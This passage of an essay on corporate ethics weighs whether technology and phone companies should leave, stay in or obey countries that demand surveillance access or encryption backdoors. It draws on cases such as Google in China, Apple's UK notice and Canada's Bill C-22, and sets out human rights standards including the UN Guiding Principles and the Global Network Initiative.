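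The more important dispute is whether a company's own interests can outweigh a right. Brenkert says a company must weigh its competitive position and its duties to shareholders, among other things. He rejects Santoro's claim that a company has no duty if it can't bear the losses, but he still considers those losses when he asks how much sacrifice is reasonable. Dann and Haddow give market access no such weight.

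Brenkert also bases his position on the prediction that staying out of China would have harmed Google significantly. Google closed its censored search engine in 2010 and went on to become one of the most valuable companies in the world, which suggests that it could bear the loss. A defender of staying can drop this premise and argue instead that the service benefits its users. A phone operator whose whole business is in one country could still say that leaving would destroy it. That is a reason to forgive it for staying, but its users may be no better off.

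### Conditions for staying

Defenders of staying usually attach conditions. In 2006, when American companies were being criticised over China, the internet law scholar Jonathan Zittrain suggested three principles, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Principles needed on China's Net censorship*. Companies should disclose the restrictions they impose on users, take no active part in repression, and interpret restrictive rules as liberally as possible. The second principle is very demanding when a repressive government wants user data. If handing over a dissident's messages counts as taking part, a company has to refuse the order or make sure it doesn't have the messages.

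A company facing access demands can turn these principles into specific rules. The easiest is to refuse requests that have no legal basis, such as a phone call from an officer without a warrant. Local law allows the company to refuse, so a company that complies with such requests can hardly claim to be limiting harm. Informal pressure on its staff can still make refusal risky.

The company should also read valid orders narrowly. If the police have a warrant for one week of an account's records, it should not send a year of them to save time. Reading orders narrowly is harder when the rules are vague. The Chinese government never told Google which terms to block, so Google made its own list by studying what was already unavailable in China. Brenkert observes that such uncertainty may lead companies to censor more than they have to. Similarly, a nervous compliance officer could hand over any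 data the police might want.

A company that stays should keep sensitive data outside the country or not collect it at all. Officers who arrest a local manager gain little if no one in the local office can open the files. A law that requires local storage removes this protection, and the company then has to decide whether to withdraw the product. Google in effect made that decision in advance when it withheld its email service.

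Openness with users matters because people who know about a risk can act on it. Google told users when it had removed search results, and Yahoo added a general notice in late July 2006. Brenkert wanted Google to go further by publishing the terms it filtered, naming the authorities that required this and helping people get round the filter. The Chinese government seems very unlikely to license a company that did all that. Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, says that technology companies in China seldom disclose the extent of the censorship demands they face. Secrecy laws make it even harder to disclose demands for surveillance access. A company can at least tell users what data it stores and who could order it to hand that data over.

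Finally, the company should decide in advance what would make it leave. Google promised to monitor the situation, but that doesn't commit a company to anything specific. The condition for leaving should be a particular event, such as an order to give the government direct access to its systems or to read the messages of people whom no court has named. The board should choose this event before the business grows large, and plan how to get staff to safety. Publishing the condition makes the company's threat to leave more believable, but it also shows the government how far it can go without losing the company.

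### Each concession makes the next easier

Critics doubt that companies will keep to such conditions. A service that has built a system to store metadata for 30 days can extend that to 90 by changing a setting. Its local business may also have grown, so leaving would cost more than it would have a year earlier. The government can keep each new demand small enough that nobody at the company thinks it is worth leaving over.

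McKune and Deibert (2018), in *Google's Dragonfly*, describe how governments have pressed companies across the industry to police their platforms in so many ways that controls on information have come to seem normal. They suggest that Google's leaders may no longer have seen a business reason to resist China once other countries' laws had begun to resemble China's. The effects can also reach people outside China. Article 19 cites Peter Humphrey, a corporate fraud investigator based in Britain, who reported temporarily losing access to his LinkedIn account after posting criticism of the Chinese government.

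One reply is to compare every demand with the conditions when the company entered the country. An increase from 90 days to 120 looks minor until it is compared with the original zero. Brenkert offers another reply when he considers the objection that his view would let companies under pressure pay bribes. He answers that the danger is coming to accept the wrong as the status quo. A company that keeps calling its conduct wrong has a continuing reason to end it, and outsiders have grounds to press it to do so.

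Guilt seems a weak safeguard on its own, since the people who should feel it often leave the company or get used to the work. Google closed its censored Chinese search engine after four years, which shows that a company can reverse a concession, but Google earned most of its money outside China. The objection is much stronger against a company that depends on the country for its income, because an exit point means little if leaving would bankrupt the company.

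### Profit described as engagement

Nearly every company that stays in a repressive country can say that it is there to help. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that going into China was more about getting people information than about business, and that he expected little profit there for years. *Google's misleading justification* rejects this account of Google's motives. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, considers a franker defence, that Google owes it to its shareholders to enter a very profitable market. A company could easily say in public that it is staying to help people while acting for its shareholders.

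A defender of staying can reply that the company's motives matter little, since the nurse's messages are just as safe if it protects them because privacy sells. Outsiders can also judge the company's sincerity by whether it gives up revenue to protect users. Google gave up whatever it might have earned from email in China, whereas a company that has never turned down any revenue there gives its users little reason to believe it. Even a sincere company, though, may be wrong about whether its presence helps.

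*Google's misleading justification* also disputes that Google.cn helped. People in China could already use Google's Chinese-language search on American servers, though their government sometimes filtered it, so the new site "just makes the experience of having your internet searches censored a bit more slick". Human Rights Watch, as Brenkert quotes it, found that Google.cn let users reach substantially more on sensitive political and religious subjects than its Chinese competitors did. Both claims can be true, because the first compares Google.cn with the old Google and the second compares it with Chinese competitors such as Baidu. Google.cn added little for people who would have put up with the slow foreign site but more for those about to switch to Baidu, and Baidu's growth suggests that many people were switching.

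### Evidence that staying helped

The benefit of staying should be measured against what would have happened to users if the company had left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company refuses 300 of 1,000 police orders for user data. The police correct the paperwork on 250 of them and get the data anyway, so the company withholds data in only 50 cases. If its replacement would have withheld data in 20, staying made a difference in 30. A transparency report that counted only refusals would overstate the benefit by showing 300. Companies could publish most of the real figures.

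Telenor's compliance rate in Bangladesh implies that it turned down fewer than a hundred requests in a year. Many of the requests it met may have been ordinary police work, and Telenor may have supplied less than officers asked for, which the rate would not show. Still, a defender of staying in Bangladesh would have to point to something other than refusals, such as data that Telenor never collected.

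Evidence about what happened to users would be more convincing. Defence lawyers could record which company's data appeared in each political prosecution. If data from the company that stayed appeared in far fewer cases per user than data from its rivals, that would be good evidence that its limits worked. The rivals' users might be more politically active, so researchers would need to compare similar people. They could also compare prosecutions before and after a company left.

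Influence on the government is harder to establish. A company might show that officials dropped or narrowed a demand after it objected, ideally with dated drafts, but officials may have changed their minds for other reasons. Signs that staying has failed are easier to find. A company may come to treat orders exactly as its local rivals do, as Yahoo's search engine nearly did with censorship in 2006, or it may stay past the point at which it had decided to leave.

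## The case for obeying the law

People who want companies to leave and people who want them to stay both let the company judge how much surveillance is too much. People who hold the third position leave that judgement to parliaments and courts. They accept that a company can challenge an order in court, but think it should not use the prospect of leaving to get a law changed.

Most people already expect companies in other industries to obey laws they dislike. Banks, for example, must report suspicious transfers, and a bank that threatened to close its branches unless parliament scrapped the rule would get little sympathy. Defenders of obedience argue that messaging services should be held to the same standard.

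### Who should weigh privacy against safety

Reasonable people disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety. A woman whose violent former husband is a police officer may fear any system that lets the police read messages. A father whose daughter was blackmailed online may want the police to have that power. Both live under the same law, so they need a fair way to choose it, and an election gives each of them one vote. Their representatives can hear from the police and privacy groups, and voters can later vote those representatives out.

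Such a vote is meant to bind people who still think the result is a mistake. If companies had to obey only the laws they agreed with, the vote would settle nothing. So a company that shows a law strikes the balance badly has given a reason to amend it, but not yet to disobey it. The argument doesn't assume that legislatures usually get the balance right.

Canada's lawful access bill, Bill C-22, would require communications providers to be technically able to comply with surveillance warrants. Mike McGuire, an official at the public safety department, told a House of Commons committee in May 2026 that the bill creates no new power to intercept communications. Canadian law already allows police to read a suspect's messages if a judge approves. A company that designs its service so that police cannot read messages even with a warrant is, in effect, overriding that law for its own users.

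Critics can reply that a warrant lets the police search but doesn't guarantee that they will find anything. A warrant for a house, for example, doesn't oblige the owner to have kept old letters. This is a good answer as long as the law doesn't require companies to keep or unlock data. Once a legislature imposes such a requirement, a company that refuses to comply has to explain why the legislature had no right to impose it.

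Opponents can also defeat these laws through ordinary politics. The law professor Leah West told the same House of Commons committee that Bill C-22 was, by her count, Canada's ninth attempt to pass lawful access legislation.

### Accountability

Nobody elected Apple's directors or Signal's president. Companies do answer to their users, who can switch apps at any time, and this may be a stronger check than an election every four years. But companies' decisions also affect people who aren't their users. A blackmail victim who doesn't use the blackmailer's app can't punish the company by leaving, but she can vote against a government that fails to catch him.

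Officials add that judges and watchdogs supervise their work. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords in March 2025 that the Investigatory Powers Act contains "robust safeguards", according to Hansard (2025), the official record. He said that the authorities obtain data only exceptionally, and only when necessary and proportionate. In Canada, McGuire said that officials would get no direct access to company systems and that the intelligence commissioner would have to approve ministerial orders to companies. A company needs no such outside approval to refuse an order.

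This argument depends on the law's safeguards, and some of its supporters don't want more of them. In *No Compromise*, Geist (2026) describes a hearing at which a senator asked four Canadian police representatives whether obligations on providers should have to be necessary and proportionate. All four said no, although Lord Hanson had used the same words to reassure British peers. Geist is a critic of the bill, but the answers are on the record. A Senate committee added the requirement against the government's wishes, which is some evidence that legislatures can provide the safeguards that defenders of obedience expect from them.

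### Equality before the law

Australian officials say technology companies are "not above the rule of law", according to ChannelNews' *Signal Threatens to Leave Australia Over Encryption Backdoor Demands*. Mike Burgess, head of the Australian security service ASIO, has urged companies to unlock encrypted messages for terrorism and national security investigations, noting that extremists abroad use the companies' services.

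Suppose judges issue identical warrants against two drug dealers. One sends ordinary texts, and the phone operator hands them over. The other uses an encrypted app, and the police get nothing. The same law applies to both dealers, but the second has avoided it through his choice of app. The operator can also complain that it pays for interception equipment while its foreign competitor doesn't.

Senator Pierre Dalphond made a version of this argument in December 2026, when he asked why Canada should ask less of companies such as Apple and Signal than the United States does. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, answers that the comparison fails because the American statute excludes messaging services. Operators and apps inside Canada are still treated differently, but there is a reason for this. An operator can already listen to a call on its network, whereas Signal would have to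 redesign its app for everyone, so the same legal duty would be far worse for Signal's users.

### How often encryption blocks investigations

Officials' main argument is public safety. The Home Office (2025) told Parliament that Britain has long protected privacy while making sure it can act against child sexual abusers and terrorists. Darcy Fleury, the police chief of Thunder Bay in Ontario, asked Canadian MPs to imagine a missing 14-year-old whose parents think someone she met online is exploiting her. In his example, the police have only a username, and it can take them hours or days to confirm which company holds the account and get basic details about it.

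Hardly anyone would want a company to delay the police in such a case. But Fleury's example calls for fast answers from data companies already have, which they can provide without weakening encryption. Fleury also reported that a five-person unit had investigated 184 cyber-related cases in a year and identified 20 victims. The unit achieved this under the existing law, and the figures don't show how many victims it failed to find because it couldn't read a message.

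The best regular figures on how encryption affects lawful interception come from American wiretaps, which a judge must approve. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorised wiretaps. Investigators met encryption in 525 of them, or 30 percent, and could not read the messages in 486. In 2015 they met it in only 13 out of 4,148. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) used the 2015 count to dispute the Obama administration's warnings about encryption. That was fair at the time, but encryption has since become a routine obstacle to wiretaps.

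The true share may be higher than 30 percent. Prosecutors sent no data on 329 of the 1,735 wiretaps, and leaving those out raises the share to 37 percent. A wiretap costs about $93,000 on average, so investigators might not request one if they know that a suspect uses an encrypted app. The count also excludes foreign intelligence surveillance, as the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) notes, so it probably misses many terrorism and espionage cases.

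But investigators who encounter encryption don't necessarily lose the case. They may fail to read one app and still hear everything the suspect says on the phone, and the figures don't show how many encrypted wiretaps led to arrests. About half of all wiretap applications were mainly about drugs, so the figures reveal little about child abuse. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder notes that prosecutors and judges have criticised the annual report as outdated and incomplete, though it is the only regularly published account that isn't anecdotal.

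The 2025 *Special Report on the Lawful Access to Communications* by NSICOP, a committee of parliamentarians that reviews Canada's security agencies, found that neither the federal police nor the intelligence service systematically tracks how often encryption blocks access. They could offer only anecdotes, and senior officials repeatedly said that when they couldn't read messages, they found other ways to get the information.

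NSICOP still accepted that the agencies face significant challenges. Other ways of getting evidence take time and money, hacking a suspect's device often fails, and metadata isn't always a substitute for content. The committee also repeated the intelligence service's statement that 90 percent of internet traffic is encrypted, but that figure includes ordinary traffic such as shopping and banking and doesn't measure how many investigations fail. No government official asked the committee for a law forcing companies to build special access to encrypted messages.

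The lack of data is an old problem. In 2015 Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data" (The Intercept, *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories*, 2015). The Canadian agencies have had plenty of time since then to start collecting it.

*Going dark?* (Hartel and van Wegberg, 2023) compared 1,282 Dutch court verdicts from 2015 to 2020, mostly in serious cases. Courts convicted 94.8 percent of defendants who used WhatsApp, 93.4 percent of those who used PGP phones (expensive secure handsets that organised criminals favoured), and 91.9 percent of a comparison group that used neither. The differences were not statistically significant. But Dutch police had often obtained messages from the companies that sold the secure phones, for instance from their servers, so the convictions don't show that encrypted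 messages were unnecessary as evidence.

The study also can't show how many cases never reached court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police investigate 100 suspects who use encryption and 100 who don't. They find enough evidence to charge 40 of those who use it and 80 of those who don't. If courts convict 95 percent of those charged in each group, the conviction rates are identical, but encryption has halved the number of convictions, from 76 to 38. Hartel and van Wegberg acknowledge that their data cannot show the effect on investigations.

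Encryption now regularly stops American investigators from reading live messages, but nobody knows how many crimes go unsolved as a result. A legislature may act on uncertain evidence, and companies don't have better figures. But only the police and intelligence agencies can collect those figures, and it is hard to justify an order that exposes every user to risk when the police can't say how much it would help them.

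### Obeying, leaving and threatening to leave

People who say that a company should obey the law may mean one of three things. They may think that it must comply with an order and that even leaving the country to avoid one is wrong. They may think that it can leave but must not stay and disobey. Or they may accept that it can leave but object when it threatens to.

Democratic authority doesn't support a duty to stay and comply. A company can normally stop serving a country because it is losing money there, so it would be strange if it couldn't leave for reasons of conscience. But a phone operator may have accepted a licence that obliges it to keep the network running, and a company that already has a valid warrant for a kidnapper's records should hand them over before it leaves.

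The view that a company may leave but not disobey has much better support. When India ordered VPN providers to keep customer records in 2022, the junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that providers unwilling to follow the rules would have to pull out. A government that says this claims authority only over companies that operate in its territory. Apple acted consistently with this view when it withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users and went to court.

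Signal's position is less clear. Tiwari promised Canadian MPs that it would leave a market rather than betray its users, according to Narcity's *MPs get an earful from opponents of 'lawful access' bill*, but in practice it refuses orders and keeps operating until the government has the app blocked. This is disobedience, even if Signal ends up leaving. Signal can argue that it refuses openly and leaves the final decision to the government, much as people who break a law in protest accept arrest. The comparison is imperfect, because protesters risk prison, while a company with no staff or property in Canada risks little beyond losing its Canadian users.

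Critics of companies that threaten to leave worry about unequal influence. A multinational can give up one market, but a Canadian phone operator can't leave Canada, and a citizen can't easily leave either. If legislators soften a law because a foreign company might leave, the company has used its customers' dependence to gain influence that few voters have.

If a company is free to leave a country but not to say so while parliament debates a surveillance law, legislators will vote without knowing that the law would make it leave. Telling them is a warning if the company would leave because it can't offer its service under the new rules. It is closer to a threat if the company could accept the law and talks about leaving only to get a better deal. Outsiders can't always tell which it is, but they can check whether the company names the clause it objects to and says what change would let it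 stay.

Canadian officials say that the companies have misread the bill. Shannon Hiegel, another public safety official, told MPs that the government would not force a company with end-to-end encryption to create a systemic vulnerability. West, who wants the bill amended, agreed that it does not allow the government to force encryption open. If they are right, warnings about encryption misinform the public. But companies have some reason to want more than an assurance. Senators who backed the bill voted down an amendment that would have written this assurance into its decryption clause. Senator Tony Dean argued both that the amendment would erode the police's powers and that it was unnecessary. He replied "I obviously believe it can" when a colleague said that it couldn't be both.

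### Where voters have no say

The argument from democratic authority has almost no force in a country where citizens can't vote their rulers out. A Chinese or Burmese dissident never had a fair chance to influence the surveillance laws, so a company that obeys them isn't respecting that person's vote. The company may still have good reasons to comply, such as the safety of its staff. It should also help find a kidnapper under any government, but the reason is the victim's need, not the law's authority.

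Secret orders can be a problem in democracies. A wiretap on one suspect has to be secret to work, but a technical capability notice can change a product for everyone, which makes it more like a law, and the public can't debate it if it is secret. After praising the safeguards, Lord Hanson told peers that he could not confirm or deny that Apple had received a notice. *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025), from FIPR, a British think tank on information policy, says that companies are not allowed to reveal a notice even to a legislature such as the US Congress. Parliament approved the power in 2016, but its members could not openly examine its most controversial use.

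The courts eventually removed some of this secrecy. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), the judges set out the Home Secretary's claim that even confirming a notice would damage national security. They rejected it, as Martin (2026) reported in November in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. Defenders of obedience can say that the system worked, since an independent tribunal overruled a minister. But the process took almost two years and depended on a leak and on lawsuits by Apple and campaign groups. A smaller company might have complied, and the public might never have known.

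A hurried vote is a weaker objection. Osman (2026) reported in *Liberals force controversial lawful access bill through the House* that the Canadian government used its majority to limit debate, and that MPs on the committee sat until well after midnight. This gave MPs less time to test the government's claims, but voters can punish a government for rushing a bill, and the Senate later held its own hearings.

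People abroad have no such remedy. The first notice to Apple covered encrypted backups worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. British voters can accept more risk to their own data, but not on behalf of a journalist in Brazil. The democratic argument is therefore much stronger for an order whose effects stay inside the country than for one that weakens a product everywhere. West raised a related problem with the Canadian bill, which would let police request data directly from foreign companies. She wants judges to refuse a request if it creates a substantial risk that the target will be mistreated in another country.

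### Foreign companies and democratic legitimacy

The people abroad for whom a company may claim to speak, such as a dissident in Cairo who relies on Signal, didn't elect it or appoint its managers to negotiate with Canada. When a foreign company decides that the police in a democracy may never read certain messages, even with a judge's order, it sets a limit on public power that the public can't change. The company's home government may also take its side. The chairs of two US House committees have criticised Canada's bill, as Geist (2026) noted, and Canadians could reasonably resent it if American executives and politicians decided how their police may work.

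How serious it is for a company to refuse or withdraw depends on how much the country relies on it. Signal's refusal to rewrite its app leaves the Canadian police free to seize or hack a suspect's phone with a warrant, and Parliament free to block the app. Apple and Google supply the software for nearly all smartphones. If both withdrew from a country, its parliament would keep its legal powers but have hardly any practical alternative, so they can't plausibly say they are merely declining to sell a product. A company that large should tell lawmakers exactly what it objects to and give them time to respond before it withdraws anything.

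## Which orders a company may refuse under human rights standards

A company has a better answer to the argument from democracy if the order it refuses breaks a rule the government has accepted than if its managers merely dislike the order. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 states have joined, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. Britain, Canada, India, Pakistan and the United States have all joined. China signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Myanmar has not joined.

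### The tests for surveillance

The treaty doesn't explain what makes an interference arbitrary, so courts and UN bodies have developed tests. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) set them out in a 2014 report, which the Internet Society (2014) summarised.

Under the legality test, officials need a public law that is clear, precise and contains safeguards, so a secret regulation fails. The surveillance must also have a legitimate aim, such as protecting national security or public order. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2022) states that political or business reasons can never justify hacking someone's phone, and that these are often the real reasons when the targets are journalists.

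Surveillance is necessary if it has some chance of achieving its aim and nothing less intrusive would achieve it. It is proportionate if the benefit outweighs the harm, including harm to people who are not under suspicion. For spyware, OHCHR counted the harm to everyone who communicates with the target and to the millions of people at risk when agencies keep security flaws open to exploit them.

Someone outside the agency also has to check what it does. Human Rights Watch's summary of the 2014 report lists oversight by all branches of government and by an independent civilian agency, and a remedy for people whose privacy the state has violated. Governments accept much of this, at least formally. In a 2023 resolution, the United Nations Human Rights Council, whose members are states, named legality, necessity and proportionality among the principles for examining surveillance.

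Suppose a child disappears and her parents get a ransom call. A judge, acting under a clear, published statute, orders a phone operator to hand over ten days of call and location records for the caller's phone. The aim is to save a life, and the police have no quicker way to find the phone. The order exposes one suspect and the people that suspect called. It passes every test, and the operator should comply at once.

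Now suppose someone throws a petrol bomb at a ministry during a demonstration. A police commander orders the same operator to hand over a year of location records for every phone in the capital, citing a statute that lets the police request "information useful for public order". Catching the attacker is a legitimate aim, but the order fails the other tests. Nobody reading the statute could foresee such an order. One evening's records from the masts near the ministry would serve the investigation equally well. The order would reveal the movements of two million people, including a nurse's visits to a journalist, to find one person. Nobody outside the police has approved it.

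The operator can refuse this order and still help. A judge might approve half an hour of records from those few masts. Even those records would include peaceful demonstrators, so the judge should also limit how the police may use them.

To apply the tests, a company can look up the statute, see how many people the order covers and check whether a judge signed it. It usually can't tell whether the police have a less intrusive option, or whether they really want the records for the reason they give, because agencies don't explain their investigations to operators. It has to rely on the judge for those points, so an order without independent approval should worry it most. With direct access, the company sees no order and can't apply any of the tests.

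### When a democracy's law fails

In 2006 the European Union required its members to make phone and internet companies keep metadata on all customers for six months to two years. The European Parliament and a majority of national governments had approved the rule. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the data could help, but they objected that the rule covered everybody, including people with no connection to crime, and set no adequate limits on who could see the data. The court applied the EU's own charter of rights, whose tests closely resemble those under the Covenant.

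The day after the judgment, the Swedish operator Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop keeping the data. The regulator ordered it to continue under Swedish law, and Tele2 went to court. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow a country to impose general retention to fight crime, even under its own statute. The same judgment dealt with a British retention law. Geist cites both rulings, and similar limits from Germany's constitutional court, to argue that Canada's proposed retention mandate was out of line with other democracies.

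In 2020 the court relaxed its position somewhat, letting governments require companies to keep everyone's call and location records for a limited period when the country faces a genuine and serious threat to its national security. It still doesn't accept a permanent duty to keep those records in case the police need them.

These rulings are the best evidence that a law passed through normal democratic procedures can still fail the tests. The judges were interpreting rights that the same governments had signed up to, so the result is more than a company's opinion. OHCHR also wrote in its 2014 report that mandatory retention "appears neither necessary nor proportionate". In 2022 it warned against an EU plan that would have undermined encryption, according to *United Nations report voices digital rights groups’ concerns over encryption* (2022) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.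 But OHCHR's views don't bind anyone, and the European rulings don't bind Canada, India or the United States.

The courts corrected the mistake and no company had to leave, as defenders of obedience can point out. But the correction took eight years, during which companies kept records on hundreds of millions of people. Tele2 had a court judgment to rely on when it stopped keeping them, while an operator that refused in 2007 would have had only its own reading of the law.

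### The UN Guiding Principles

The Covenant binds states, not companies. The main standard for companies is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should deal with harm they are involved in. This responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws", wherever a company operates. It covers at least the rights in the Universal Declaration and the two main human rights covenants, so a phone company in Myanmar should respect the right to privacy even though Myanmar hasn't joined the Covenant.

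The principles also give some support to those who want companies to obey. States have a duty to protect people from abuse by others, and companies should not undermine a state's ability to meet its human rights obligations, for example by weakening its judicial processes. An operator that ignored the judge's order about the kidnapped child would violate this standard.

Under Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights, and "seek ways to honour" those rights when the two conflict. If local conditions make it impossible to respect the rights fully, a company should do so as far as possible and be able to show its efforts. If ordered to hand over the whole capital's records, the operator would ask for a judge's approval, offer the half-hour of records instead and keep a record of its objections.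 If the police threatened to arrest its staff, it would hand over as little as it could.

The standard is stricter for gross abuses. Companies should treat the risk of contributing to them as a matter of legal compliance, partly because they may face prosecution or lawsuits in other countries. According to the commentary, the weight of international criminal case law is that people aid a crime if they knowingly give practical help that has a substantial effect on it. Under that test, an operator that sends protesters' locations to a unit it knows to be torturing them can't defend itself by saying it didn't want the torture to happen.

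### When to end a relationship

Principle 19 and its commentary deal with when a company should walk away. They apply to its "business relationships", which include relationships with state bodies directly linked to its operations. The reasoning runs in this order:

1. Establish how the company is involved. It may cause the harm itself, contribute to harm that someone else causes, or only have a link to the harm through its products or partners.
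2. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes, it should stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains.
3. If it only has a link to the harm, it should weigh its leverage, how crucial the relationship is to its business, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people.
4. If it has leverage, it should use it. If it has too little, it should try to gain more, for example by acting with others or offering training.
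5. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account credible assessments of the harm that this would do.
6. If the relationship is crucial, the severity of the abuse determines how long it can wait. The worse the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change.
7. For as long as it stays, it should be able to show that it is still working to reduce the harm, and it should accept the damage to its reputation, finances or legal position.

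A messaging service that secretly copies users' messages for officials contributes to the harm, so it belongs at step 2 and should stop, however little leverage it has. A company that sold the police the laptops on which they read the messages probably belongs at step 3. A phone operator whose government has its own permanent connection to the network is harder to place. The operator will want to argue that it is only linked to the abuse, because step 3 lets it weigh reasons for staying. Its critics will reply that it runs the network on which the surveillance depends. The commentary doesn't settle such cases, and the operator's duties depend heavily on the answer.

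The steps fit suppliers better than governments. A clothing company can drop an abusive factory and buy from another one nearby, but a company can't drop a government without leaving the country, or at least withdrawing the service that the order concerns. Under the commentary, a relationship is crucial if it provides something essential to the business that no one else can reasonably provide. A mobile licence meets that definition, so an operator may have more time than a foreign app, which needs nothing from the government.

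Companies also "typically have low leverage over government actors", according to *Business in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Contexts* by BSR, a sustainable business network. A company that follows the steps honestly under a repressive government will therefore often reach step 5, which only requires it to consider leaving.

### The Global Network Initiative

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the founding companies of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008. It had 22 members then (Aung, *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, 2025) and 125 by the end of 2025 (Anjum, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). The fifteen companies due for assessment in the cycle that began in 2024 include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia, Orange, Telenor and Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar. Apple and Signal, whose disputes with governments have drawn the most attention,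 are not among them.

The Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles* repeats the main privacy tests, including necessity and proportionality, and its wording on conflicts with local law is nearly the same as Principle 23's. Companies must also try at all times to protect the safety and liberty of their staff.

Under the Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, a member company should ask for a written order that states its legal basis and names the official who authorised it. The company should read the order narrowly, for example by handing over data only on users in that country. If an order seems too broad or unlawful, the company should, in appropriate cases, ask officials to change it, seek help from human rights bodies or go to court. It may choose which cases to take to court based on their severity, cost and chance of success. Members also agree not to enter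 voluntary arrangements that limit users' privacy in ways the principles wouldn't allow, since officials sometimes find it easier to ask for voluntary help than to get a warrant.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) doesn't tell its members when to leave a country. In *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*, it accepts that following the principles may lead a government to block a company's service, and that a company may decide to leave partly because of a government's disregard for human rights. It also notes that some members have publicly argued they can do more by staying.

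Every two or three years, assessors accredited by the Global Network Initiative (GNI) examine each member company's procedures and a set of real cases. They can't take a job with the company for the following 12 months. Under changes that Aung describes, a group drawn from GNI's wider membership reviews the assessors' report before the board decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to implement the principles "with improvement over time". According to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, the board can require corrective steps, place a company under special review or end its membership.

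Six companies completed assessments in 2025, according to Anjum's *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026). The phone group MTN, the video-call company Zoom and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were assessed for the first time. Wikimedia was advised to write down standard procedures for answering demands from different countries, and MTN to simplify its human rights handbook for regional staff who aren't experts. The advice to MTN is useful because regional staff often receive the orders.

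GNI membership is decent evidence that a company has procedures for bad orders, but much weaker evidence that it handled any particular order well. GNI acknowledges that it can't check each of the thousands of requests that large companies receive. It keeps its assessments confidential so that companies will discuss sensitive cases, and it anonymizes most of the cases it publishes. A user can learn that MTN's handbook was too complicated, but usually not which orders a company obeyed. Companies also sit on the board that judges other companies, though so do civil society groups, investors and academics.

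### Responsible exit

As step 5 above implies, a company that leaves responsibly first identifies and reduces the harm its exit will cause. Under GNI's guidelines, members should carry out a human rights impact assessment before leaving a market, especially one where privacy is poorly protected. They should start early enough for the findings to affect the decision, and listen to people inside the country. Once an operator has signed the sale of its network, an assessment can no longer change who gets its customers' call records. The complaint against Telenor over its sale in Myanmar was partly about how well it had examined such risks.

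A company also has to consider who would take over from it. The Institute for Human Rights and Business raised this concern in *Staying or Leaving Myanmar Part 2*, a year after the country's 2021 coup.

OHCHR issued guidance in August 2023, *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts*. The office uses "challenging contexts" for places suffering from disaster, conflict, systematic abuse by the state or a failure of regulation to protect people, according to *Human Rights Due Diligence in Challenging Contexts* (2024) by the Joint ETIs, a group of ethical trade organisations. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Guidance on Responsible Business in Challenging Contexts* (2024) covers decisions to stay or leave after events such as coups. Neither organisation offers a formula. The UN's deputy human rights chief said in a 2024 speech that there was "no one-size-fits-all solution", according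 to *UN Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights speaking at Responsible Business*.

OHCHR's most direct advice to technology companies on access demands is still in its 2014 report. According to the report, a company facing a demand that falls short of human rights standards should read it narrowly, ask about its legal basis, insist on a court order and be open with users about the risks. The office's recent work has mostly dealt with other questions. Its 2025 privacy report covered discrimination by data-driven technologies, according to Humanists International's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2025). A June 2026 report on new digital technologies based its advice on human rights due diligence, meaning continuous checks for harm, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. For a further report, on people who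 defend human rights, OHCHR has asked for evidence on surveillance, encryption and how companies respond to harm, according to Digital Watch's *OHCHR seeks inputs on protecting human rights defenders in the digital age*.

In November 2026, GNI asked the UN's new expert on freedom of expression to give priority to governments' growing powers over data. It also called for independent oversight and for remedies for people whose data officials obtain unlawfully, according to Anjum's *GNI Submission on the Strategic Priorities of the UN Special Rapporteur* (2026).

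### What the standards leave undecided

The Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law, as their preamble states. A company that ignores them may lose its reputation, its investors or its place in GNI, but it breaks the law only if its conduct also violates national law. The principles also never require a company to leave a country.

People on all three sides of the debate over leaving can cite the same document. Those who want companies to obey can cite the duty to comply with all applicable laws, those who want them to stay can cite the duty to honour rights "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances", and those who want them to leave can cite the duty to stop contributing to harm. Much depends on whether leaving counts as a "possible" way to honour users' rights. If it does, a company that could leave but stays and complies hasn't done all it could. If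 it doesn't, the company has done enough once it has narrowed the order and objected.

The standards are least helpful when a democracy with working courts issues a disproportionate order. GNI notes that even advanced democracies pass laws that conflict with human rights, but says recent concern has focused on countries with weak rule of law. Guidance on leaving a country mostly concerns coups, wars and systematic abuse. A data retention mandate in a country with free elections is very different from these crises, but it could still fail the proportionality test, as Europe's did.

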